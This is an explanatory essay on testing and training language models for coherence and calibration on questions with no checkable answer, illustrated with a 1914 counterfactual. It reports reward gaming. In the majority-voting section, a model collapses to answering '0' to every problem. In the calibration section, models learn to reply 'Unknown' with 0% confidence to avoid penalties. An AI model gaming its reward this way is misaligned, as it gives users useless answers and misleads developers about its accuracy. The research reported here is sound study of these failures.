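In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned ten rules of probability into tests. Here are six of the tests, with invented credences about a Europe in which Gavrilo Princip missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914.

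| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its negation add up to 1 | War 0.6, so no war 0.4 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one claim get the same credence | War "by the end of 1920" and "before 1 January 1921" |
| Consequence | If one claim implies another, it can't be more likely | War by 1916 is no more likely than war by 1920 |
| Conjunction | "Both" is no more likely than either claim, and at least their sum minus 1 | War 0.6, Russian revolution 0.7, so both between 0.3 and 0.6 |
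| Conditional | Credence in A, times credence in B given A, equals credence in both | War 0.6, Britain fights if there is war 0.8, so war with Britain in it 0.48 |
| Expected evidence | The overall credence is the weighted average of the conditional ones | See below |

The expected-evidence check suits conditional answers. Answer B in the sample rubric gave 55% overall, with 70% if Germany would have reacted to Russia's growth by striking early and 30% if not. Those figures imply a 62.5% chance of an early strike. If the model gives only 40% when a user asks about that separately, the overall chance should be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 46%, and the model has to change at least one of its four answers (55%, 70%, 30% or 40%).

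A careless tester can find incoherence where there is none. A careful model could give different probabilities for questions beginning "If Princip had missed" and "If the archduke had survived", even though the two look like paraphrases, because the second also covers histories in which the archduke survives but Sophie dies. Paleka and colleagues had a language model reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation.

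### Putting a price on incoherence

A model that says 48% one day and 50% the next hasn't made a serious mistake, so a useful test has to measure the size of a failure. *Consistency Checks* does this with an arbitrage metric. It treats the credences as prices in a market that rewards traders for moving a price towards the truth, with the reward based on the logarithm of the price. The score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee. For a credence a in a claim and b in its negation, it comes to:

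guaranteed profit = −2 × log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a and b add up to 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the profit is zero. A model fails a check if the profit is 0.01 or more, which is about the profit for credences of 0.5 and 0.6. The Sarajevo pair, 0.6 and 0.55, clearly fails with a profit of 0.023. The logarithm makes the metric stricter near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 give a profit of 0.057, although their sum is 0.1 away from 1, just like the sum of 0.5 and 0.6.

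The researchers then asked whether more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. They tested 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 242 questions from prediction sites and 1,000 questions written from news articles, all with known outcomes. Lower is better for both the arbitrage metric and the Brier score, so a positive correlation between them means the more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

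| Check | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The combined score did slightly better than a general-knowledge test, whose error rate correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. Models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, which explains part of both results. The weak results for negation are less surprising because a model can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks by answering "50%" to everything. A model that does this fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

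Making forecasts coherent did not reliably make them more accurate. The arbitrage calculation also gives the prices that a trader would leave behind, which are 0.526 for war and 0.474 against in the Sarajevo pair. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaced GPT-4o mini's answers with prices corrected in this way. It did better on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks or on the actual outcomes. This makes sense because the correction only averages the model's existing opinions. Moving the probability of war from 0.6 to 0.526 happens to help a little if the evidence supports 0.3, but it would do harm if the evidence supported 0.7.

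### What newer models get wrong

The simplest consistency checks no longer separate the best models. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven frontier models probability questions with exact answers and found that they passed simple checks almost everywhere. They had more trouble when the answer depended on a hidden factor that they had to infer from records in the prompt. By the expected-evidence rule, the credence in an outcome should then equal the average over the possible values of the hidden factor. GPT-6.1 Sol's credences were off by 0.08 log-odds on average and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.12, or about two and three percentage points near a credence of 0.5.

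Within every model, questions with larger gaps also had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62, so a developer could use the gap to choose which answers to review. The length of a model's reasoning made no difference to its coherence. The most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

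Andrews and Sarkar tested a wider range of models, fifteen in all, on forecasting the next day's returns of individual shares. They sorted returns into four bands and asked about every combination of bands, one question per conversation. Then they calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked, which would be 7.5 cents for the Sarajevo pair. The average ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. The models ranked in nearly the same order on coherence as on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.91), although their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

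Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's answers ten times as incoherent. A tester should therefore ask about Sarajevo plainly, then again after the user has mentioned a holiday in Bosnia. Exact agreement is an unrealistic standard, though. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of models' internal measures of belief, found that no model was exactly coherent in more than 0.206% of cases on any subject.

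All the accuracy figures come from questions with known answers. A developer who uses coherence to judge answers about 1914 has to assume that coherence and accuracy are related in the same way there.

### Rewarding the commonest answer

Consistency can also serve as a training reward. The most common method asks a model the same question many times and rewards it for agreeing with itself. In outline, following Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, it works like this:

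1. The model answers a question 16 times, with some randomness in each attempt.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
3. Attempts that reached this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The procedure repeats with other questions, and later with the same ones.

Suppose the model answers that war would have come in ten of the 16 answers and that it wouldn't have in the other six. The average reward is 0.625, so each "war" answer is 0.375 above it and each "no war" answer is 0.625 below it. Training then raises the probability of "war", which makes "war" more likely to win the next vote. A model that answers "war" 60% of the time produces a majority for it in about 79% of groups of 16, splitting ties evenly. At 70%, the figure is 95%.

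Majority voting can help on a mathematics problem, because a model often makes different mistakes in different attempts but reaches the same right answer. On the Sarajevo question, a model that said "war" in 60% of its attempts may have been reflecting the evidence rather well, but majority voting would train it to say "war" every time.

A model can also earn this reward by giving the same answer regardless of the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could do this by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. Rahman and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on science problems with majority-vote rewards. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was correctly working out the answer to a chemistry problem, 68.4 grams of sugar, but then giving its final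 answer as 0. On a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Because all its attempts agreed, each earned the full reward.

Only the models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting without collapsing. A small Llama model that had failed also improved under majority voting after the researchers trained it on step-by-step solutions.

### Why majority voting often works anyway

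Despite this loophole, majority-vote rewards often work nearly as well as true ones. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* by looking at a whole batch, the group of questions whose rewards the training procedure combines into one update. In batches of ordinary size, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the other questions account for the rest. Wrong votes mostly cancel out if they push the model in unrelated directions, while correct votes push it in a common direction and add up.

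In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers calculated that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

They also corrupted the true rewards and measured the cosine of the angle between the resulting update and the correct one. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and a negative cosine means the corrupted update points away from the correct one. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping about 30% this way reduced it to −0.13. Majority voting gave a cosine of 0.997. Whether the errors have something in common therefore matters much more than how many there are.

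Even so, training on true answers improved accuracy more than training on majority votes. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the model's majority answer was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on majority votes and 84.5% after training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where the same misconception affects many questions, or where training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate.

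Historical counterfactuals look like such a case. People tend to see whatever happened as inevitable. If a model has learned this tendency from its training data, it will lean towards answers like "war would have come anyway" and "Rome would have fallen anyway". Those errors all point the same way, so a larger batch would not cancel them.

### How an early accident becomes permanent

When two answers start out close, chance can decide which one the model adopts. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the odds. In the simplest case, where training can adjust the score of each answer separately:

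chance that the runner-up wins = chance that Z > gap ÷ (σ × √η)

Here Z is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the gap is the leader's initial advantage in score, σ measures the randomness of the votes and η is the size of the training steps. With no gap, each answer wins half the time. The runner-up wins 16% of the time if the gap equals σ × √η, and about 2% of the time if the gap is twice that. Smaller steps favour the initial leader because more votes contribute before one answer wins.

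In a real network, changing the score of one answer also changes the scores of the others. Hwang and colleagues corrected for this using measurements made before training, and predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. They tested three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the groups they went on training for 300 steps, the answer didn't change on any of the 1,792 decided questions. The initial favourite won 68% of the time when 64 questions shared a training run, compared with 83% when each question was trained alone. The answers were single letters, so the exact formula may not hold for essays.

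A developer can check whether a model's answer is an accident of training by training the model twice with different random samples. If one copy puts the probability that a war would have happened near 100% and the other puts it near 0%, neither answer should be trusted. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than disagreement is of unreliability, because both copies started with the same biases.

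### When no test set can reveal a collapse

Rahman and colleagues discovered the collapse only because they kept testing the model on problems with known answers, since the reward alone would have looked like success. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, recorded a milder version on competition mathematics. Agreement among the model's attempts rose much faster under majority voting than under rewards based on the true answers. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy then levelled off too. Majority voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while rewarding the true answers raised it to 62.7%. If the questions had been about 1914, the developer could have measured the rising agreement but not the accuracy.

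A model rewarded for consistency is more likely to settle on a stock reply, such as "Probably, but it was close", than to answer "0" to a question about Sarajevo. The stock reply is also harder to notice, because it sounds sensible for almost any historical counterfactual and a reader who sees it once has no reason to object. To catch it, the developer has to compare answers across questions where the evidence points in clearly different directions, and check that each verdict follows from the reasoning given for it. Mixing in checkable history questions also helps, although a model can stay accurate on those while giving stock replies to the rest.

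Some remedies consider how many of a model's answers agree, as well as which answer is most common. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that majority answers were much less reliable when the majority was small. Their method gives each answer credit according to its share of the votes, reduces the weight of questions on which the model disagrees with itself, and penalises all the attempts when agreement is very low. Across six benchmarks, one small model averaged 51.0% with this method, against 42.2% with ordinary majority voting and 51.4% with true answers. Giving less weight to divided questions would preserve some of the doubt about Sarajevo, but it would not protect against a mistake the model makes every time. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated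 errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

### Internal coherence maximisation

A more ambitious method looks for a whole set of answers that support one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximisation (ICM). It starts with a pretrained model and a list of unlabelled claims, and searches for the best way to mark each one true or false:

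score = α × (sum over claims of log P(its label, given all the other labelled claims)) − number of contradictions

P is the model's own probability, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that all the labels follow a single idea. This part alone would give a high score to marking everything "true". The second part prevents this by applying simple rules, for example that two different answers to one problem can't both be right.

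The search starts by labeling about eight claims at random. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. Developers then train the model on the final labels.

This method did as well as training on the true labels in tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. It also reached 80% accuracy at guessing from a blog post whether the author was a man or a woman, compared with 60% for human annotators. The researchers found these results suspiciously good, so they reran the experiments with the true labels deleted from the files, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code.

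They then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the pretrained model. To demonstrate this, the researchers defined the better of two poems as whichever mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's training data connects the sun with good poetry.

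On uncheckable questions, more than one idea may produce consistent labels. Take three claims about what would have happened if Princip had missed: Germany would have attacked before Russia grew too strong, another Balkan crisis would have drawn Russia in, and a general war would have come by 1920. A historian who thinks war was on its way marks all three true, and one who thinks 1914 was an accident marks all three false. If the model can predict each label from the other two with a probability of 0.8, both sets score 3 × log 0.8, or −0.67. A mixed set with probabilities of 0.3 scores −3.6. The method would reject the mixed set but provides no basis for choosing between the two consistent ones.

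*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. In this theory, a set of answers is coherent when the pretrained model assigns the whole set a high probability, so maximising coherence amounts to preferring the answers with the shortest description given the model's training data. This is a good rule to the extent that the training data is a good guide to the subject, as it usually is for school mathematics. For the July crisis, the rule would favour the account that fits most easily with the existing books, including their shared mistakes.

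### Do truths about values fit together?

All these methods assume that true answers agree with one another. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, by the philosopher Queloz, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as suggesting that models might overcome errors in their training text because there is "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world". In geography, for example, if New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, so a model that has learned one fact can infer the other. Lies are harder to fit with other facts, as a detective finds when colluding witnesses contradict something she has established.

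Queloz doubts that values form such a web. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, which can conflict and can't be measured in a common unit. Honesty may require telling a friend the truth when kindness requires silence. When two beliefs about geography conflict, a reasonable person becomes less sure of both until she finds out which is false, but two conflicting beliefs about what she owes her friend may both be true. She then has to decide which obligation matters more this time, and overriding the other leaves her with regret or a reason to apologise.

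If a person or government can have two real obligations that cannot both be met, filtering a model's moral claims for consistency removes true ones. Suppose a model holds that a government ought to spend its last million dollars on feeding people who are hungry today, and also that it ought to spend the same million on protecting people who will live 10,000 years from now. These claims contradict each other only if we add two principles: that anyone obliged to do each of two things is obliged to do both, and that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. A developer who builds those principles into a consistency check will train the model to drop one of the obligations, and users will never learn from the model that there was a competing one.

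Utilitarians reject pluralism because they measure everything by well-being, so they think a conflict between values shows that someone has miscalculated. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Queloz quotes, thinks we must make our values clear and consistent before putting them into machines. Queloz answers that our moral ideas come from many traditions that came together by historical accident, and that anyone who expects these ideas to form a neat system should explain how they came to form one.

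A more practical reply, which holds even if pluralism is true, is that incoherent advice misleads people. A charity might ask a model whether to fund malaria nets or research on preventing distant disasters, and the model might recommend whichever option the question mentions first. A clash of values doesn't explain this, because the same values are at stake both times. A charity that followed each recommendation would pay to move its money back and forth.

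The two positions are compatible if the developer is careful about what she tests. A model can say that there are strong reasons on both sides, but it should say so however the user words the question. Its factual premises and any overall recommendation should be coherent, but the considerations it lists can point in different directions. Queloz would leave the final weighing to the person who has to act, which fits the conditional answers that worked best for questions about the distant future.

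### Which checks to keep out of training

Incoherence proves that at least one answer in a set is wrong, provided the questions are related in the way the tester thinks, but it doesn't show which one. If a model gives a credence of 0.6 to war and 0.55 to no war, the best estimate of the chance of war might be 0.6, 0.45 or some other number.

Coherence proves much less than incoherence does. A model that gives war a probability of 0.99 and peace 0.01 passes the negation check, and so does one that reverses the numbers. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

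A reward for coherence therefore gives all coherent answers the same score, and other pressures determine which one the model learns. If raters also like confidence, training may move the Sarajevo credences to 0.95 and 0.05, even though 0.526 and 0.474 would have passed the check equally well. A developer can detect this by recording the model's credences on a fixed set of questions before and after training, and checking whether they have moved towards 0 and 1 without any improvement in the arguments.

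Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency checks without becoming more accurate, so a developer should decide before training which checks to train on and which to keep for testing. Negation and paraphrase checks are reasonable to train on because they require few resources, the best models already nearly pass them, and users notice when a model contradicts itself. The conditional and expected-evidence checks are more useful as tests, because the conditional check tracked accuracy best in 2024 and the expected-evidence check resembles the problems that frontier models still get wrong. The developer should also keep some whole subjects out of training, along with the versions of each question that contain irrelevant details.

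Since correcting forecasts on one check did not reliably improve the others, a gain on the withheld checks would suggest that the model has learned more than how to pass the checks it was trained on. The withheld checks gradually become less informative if the developer keeps using scores on them to choose between versions of the model. She can easily replace them, because a program can generate thousands of logically related questions, and she doesn't need the answers to test whether the model's forecasts are consistent.

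## Carrying calibration over from questions that can be checked

A model's answers about 1914 can be perfectly consistent and still far too confident, because consistency checks don't compare them with the world. Another approach is to train the model on questions with known answers, such as exam questions and forecasts that have since been resolved, until 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. The developer then relies on the model to be equally well calibrated on claims that nobody can score.

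We often trust people on this basis. If an engineer's cost estimates have usually been accurate, her employer may believe her when she says that a cancelled bridge had a 70% chance of paying for itself. The employer is assuming that she judged the bridge the same way she judged the projects that went ahead.

### What has to carry over

A model has to base its confidence on signs such as how often a claim appeared in its training text, or whether several lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. Training on checkable questions teaches it how reliable those signs are for such questions. Its confidence will be calibrated on uncheckable questions only if the signs are equally reliable there:

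share of claims that are true, given certain signs, on uncheckable questions = the same share on checkable questions

Suppose a model states 80% confidence whenever many books make a claim and few dispute it. For dates and places, 80% of such claims might be true, because readers notice mistakes and later editions correct them. But nobody can show that a book is wrong to call a European war inevitable, so counterfactual claims like this one could become just as widespread even if only 60% of them are true. The model would then be overconfident by 20 percentage points about counterfactuals, even if it was well calibrated on dates and places.

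Calibration also requires a true answer for the confidence to match. If a question is indeterminate, a model can carry over at most a habit of saying so. The form of the answer may matter too, since a model that has learned to attach a probability to a two-word answer won't necessarily judge how likely each claim in an essay is to be true. Finally, a later round of RLHF could undo the calibration, because raters tend to prefer confident wording.

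### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a confidence term to the usual reward for correct answers. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program then calculates:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

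If the answer has a chance p of being right, c averages p and the Brier penalty averages p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Subtracting the penalty from c leaves an average reward of p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when the model states its confidence as q = p, which makes the average reward p². The model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because an answer with a 0.6 chance averages a reward of 0.36, while one with a 0.3 chance averages 0.09.

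Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the answer would often be uncertain. They then tested the model on six unfamiliar sets of questions covering trivia, obscure facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training | ECE, familiar task | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks |
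|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% |

Some of the calibration carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Training for correctness alone made the model's confidence less reliable on them, while the new reward roughly halved the base model's calibration error. But that error was still seven times as large as on the familiar task. The model's Brier score on unfamiliar tasks was 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 56% confidence every time. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high, and that the model can still be very confident in several answers that contradict one another.

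Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from instructing the model to think about its uncertainty. Adding those instructions to the model trained only for correctness reduced its error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.46 to 0.39. Removing them from the model trained with the new reward raised its error only from 0.21 to 0.26.

### How models game the reward

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, from July 2026, shows why increasing the confidence penalty to get more modest answers can backfire. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest attempt with a chance p of being right earns an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 0.3 chance of being right would lose 0.12 on average by trying, but would lose nothing by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong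 and stating 0% confidence.

The researchers observed this behaviour in a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a similar version of the paragraph questions. The table shows its accuracy after training with each of four rewards. The last reward uses a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, so honest attempts receive a negative reward on average unless p is above about 0.65.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
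|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Some models learned to reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero under both flawed rewards, but on another the double penalty made hardly any difference. The study does not establish what determines whether a model gives up.

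If a model gives up on trivia questions, the problem soon shows in its falling accuracy. If it has learned the same habit for historical counterfactuals, "Unknown, 0%" could be mistaken for humility, because there is no accuracy score to expose it. The researchers also leave open how to reward a justified "not enough information". The model could state 100% confidence in that reply, or it could guess and give the guess a confidence near 0%. For the Sarajevo question, the first option gives the developer a refusal and the second gives an estimate.

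Damani and colleagues' original formula avoids the incentive to give up, because p² is never negative. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also subtracts a single Brier penalty from the reward for correctness, and uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

### Training on forecasts

Forecasting is closer to the Sarajevo question than trivia is, because a forecaster has to weigh causes and can't look up the result. To train a forecasting model, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used AI models to turn about 248,000 news articles into OpenForesight, a set of roughly 52,000 questions with known outcomes. The training questions came from events up to April 2025, and the test questions from May to August. The same method also produced questions about events after the training period, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister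 by 17 July 2025.

The researchers first tried Damani and colleagues' reward, but the resulting model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Under that reward, giving up doesn't score better than an honest attempt, but it scores almost as well when a question is hard. An answer with a 0.05 chance of being right earns an average of only 0.0025. Adding another point for each correct answer raises that average to 0.0525, and reporting honest confidence still gives the highest average reward. With this change, "Unknown" replies fell to about 4%.

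The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, was more accurate and better calibrated on new forecasts. Its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting, SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). This is the best evidence here that calibration can carry over between kinds of question, although every answer was short and could be checked against an answer key. The researchers left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, and an essay about Sarajevo would raise the same difficulty.

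The model's long-term forecasts, on questions that resolve as late as 2028, also became somewhat more consistent. The main text reports improvements of 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on a second, statistical measure, but the appendix gives 15% and 4%, which match the averages of the ten checks listed there. Violations of the conjunction rule fell by 75%, while violations of the negation rule rose by 46%.

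### Using the base model as a reference

Developers can also correct a model's confidence without an answer key by comparing the model with its base model, the earlier version that has been through pretraining but not the later stages. Pretraining penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest probabilities, at least about text. Later training often replaces this rule with rewards that favour confidence.

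*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions on trivia questions. The post-trained versions were consistently more overconfident. For one family, Olmo 2, the researchers could test the model after each stage of post-training, and every method had made its calibration worse.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but well-calibrated model to correct a stronger one. In its example, the models forecast whether investments will double in value. The strong model gives half of the investments (group A) a 10% chance and the other half (group B) a 70% chance. The weak model gives every investment a 50% chance and is known to be calibrated, so half of all the investments must double. But the strong model's forecasts average only 40%.

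The method finds the forecasts that average 50% and are closest to the strong model's. With the Brier score, closeness means squared distance. The smallest change that raises the average by 10 points is to raise both forecasts by 10 points, which gives 20% for group A and 80% for group B. The corrected model still separates the two groups, which the weak model couldn't do.

This improves the Brier score whatever the true rates in the two groups, provided they average 50%.

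| True rate in group A | True rate in group B | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The gain is 0.01 in every row, even when the strong model has confused the two groups. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that the correction lowers the expected penalty by at least a certain amount under every set of true outcomes that makes the reference calibrated. If the two models' forecasts could both be calibrated at once, the method makes no correction.

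In tests on multiple-choice questions with three families of 8-billion-parameter models, the method cut the post-trained models' expected calibration error by more than 40% and left their accuracy almost unchanged. For one Qwen model, the error fell from 0.127 to 0.035, compared with 0.043 for a standard correction that used known answers. For a Llama model, it fell from 0.253 to 0.134, compared with 0.036 for the standard correction. Kong and colleagues attribute the weaker Llama result to its base model, which had unusually low confidence in its answers.

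BaseCal also uses the base model, but more directly. It gives the base model the post-trained model's answer and averages the probabilities the base model assigns to each fragment of that answer. This works for short written answers as well as multiple choice. BaseCal cut ECE by an average of 42.9% relative to the best rival method that needed no answer key. Kong and colleagues' 40% is relative to the uncorrected model, so the two percentages don't show which method is better. BaseCal still left large errors on some harder questions. With a Llama model, ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.03 on one set of trivia questions, but only from 0.45 to 0.25 on a set of questions people had typed into a search engine.

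#### What happens without a true outcome

The guarantee depends on the reference being calibrated. In the investment example, if only 40% of the investments double, the correction worsens the average Brier score by 0.01. At 45%, it leaves the score unchanged. Kong and colleagues show that the reference can contain some error, as long as the error is small compared with the correction. They suggest testing possible references on a few questions with known answers, but for historical counterfactuals those questions would have to come from another subject.

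The guarantee holds for any set of true answers, but it doesn't apply to an indeterminate question, which has no true answer. There is then no rate for the reference to match and no penalty to reduce. Restating a counterfactual as a question about chance partly restores the argument, because the table requires only the true rate in each group. If there were real chances of war in a hundred altered histories, and the reference matched their average, the correction would bring the model's estimates closer to those chances overall, but nobody could check whether the reference matched.

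A base model is also a doubtful reference here because its probability for the words "war would have come" estimates how a text is likely to continue. On a trivia question, this tends to track the truth because most writers get well-known facts right. But on the Sarajevo question, it may reflect only which view was more common in the training text, and the correction could then pull the model's estimate towards that view.

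### Counterfactuals that have answers

Some tests come closer to the questions developers care about. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, used simulated worlds in its FOCUS programme to test forecasts of counterfactuals.

Such a test might use a simulated world in which several countries trade, form alliances and fight. The model reads the history of one run in which a border dispute led to a general war, then estimates the chance of war without the dispute. The researchers remove the dispute and run the simulation again 1,000 times. If 620 runs end in war, the chance is about 62%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. They can compare the model's estimate with that figure and repeat the test with many other changes.

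A bad result would be more informative than a good one. If a model is overconfident about a world with a few simple rules, it is unlikely to be calibrated about the July crisis. A good result would show only that it can reason about altered events when the rules are fixed and it has seen how they work. Historians don't know the rules of European politics in that sense, and the simulation's designers may have left out whatever mattered most in 1914.

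Randomised trials provide real-world estimates of counterfactuals. Suppose a job-training course has 2,000 applicants and picks 1,000 by lottery. The number of unselected applicants who find work is a good estimate of how many of the selected ones would have found work without the course. A model can estimate the same number from a description of the course and the applicants before it sees the results. These questions have the same "would have" form as the Sarajevo question, but they concern averages over many people rather than a single war.

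Long-range forecasts test how far calibration lasts as questions move away from familiar events. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, and it fell faster on topics where specialists did no better than generalists. Specialists were better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

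OpenForecaster-8B showed a decline over a much shorter period, with accuracy falling gradually from May to August 2025. The model could read news up to a month before each event, so its news was no older for the later questions. The decline may reflect the growing gap between its training data and the events, or a different mix of questions, since the test had 94 questions for May and only 47 for August. Either way, a developer shouldn't assume that a calibration score from next month's events applies to predictions about the next century. She can plot the model's confidence against its accuracy at several horizons, but she will have no data for horizons anywhere near 10,000 years.

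### Choosing ways of reasoning by their record

For philosophy and values, even simulated answers are hard to come by. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested choosing a way of reasoning by its success elsewhere. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also produces a podcast, he expected AI to extend expert advice to fields such as history and philosophy, which people now treat as matters of "subjective judgement". Bentham's Bulldog describes how his proposal would work:

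1. Train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data slightly less well. Another might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases.
2. Test them on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Put the philosophical questions to the AIs that did best, and trust their answers, or combine the answers of several.

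One advantage of Shulman's plan is that AIs are graded on questions with checkable answers, so nobody has to recognise good philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog also discusses a plan that does require this, in which philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the essay by Bentham's Bulldog, and the notes to its podcast on these proposals raise the question of whether people could even tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

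The plan could help with the dispute about time. If AIs that give a lot of weight to simplicity make the best predictions in physics and biology, that is some reason to take the eternalists' argument from simplicity seriously. It isn't a strong reason, because no experiment can rule out a theory of time that is simple and false.

The plan works less well for values. Two AIs could be identical except for their starting intuitions about people living 10,000 years from now, with one counting them fully and the other counting them half as much as people alive today. Both would make the same forecasts and prove the same theorems, so their records on checkable questions could never give a reason to trust one over the other. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the worry that careful reasoning may not reach the right moral view from the wrong starting intuitions.

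He replies that training a superintelligence might also produce more accurate intuitions. People often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, and an AI may not have this limitation. This is plausible for biases that also cause mistakes on checkable questions. An AI that treated a million deaths like a thousand would make bad estimates elsewhere, so the tests could eliminate this bias. But a simple preference for people alive today could exist without causing any bad forecasts, so the tests might not remove it.

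Bentham's Bulldog adds that if this plan fails, it is hard to see how we could be assured of right answers at all. A reader commenting on Forethought's site objected that we don't have to extrapolate only from checkable questions, because we can also ask whether the AIs' methods seem reasonable in themselves and adjust for how philosophy differs. Another reader suggested adding uncheckable questions whose answers we are already confident about, which might include whether the universe began five minutes ago or whether pointless pain is bad. The first reader thought this was an improvement, but pointed out that somebody still needs a method for deciding which answers count as right.

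Agreement among the winning AIs would be some further evidence, but it would count for less if they had all learned from the same text, as it would with a panel of experts.

### Is philosophy exceptional?

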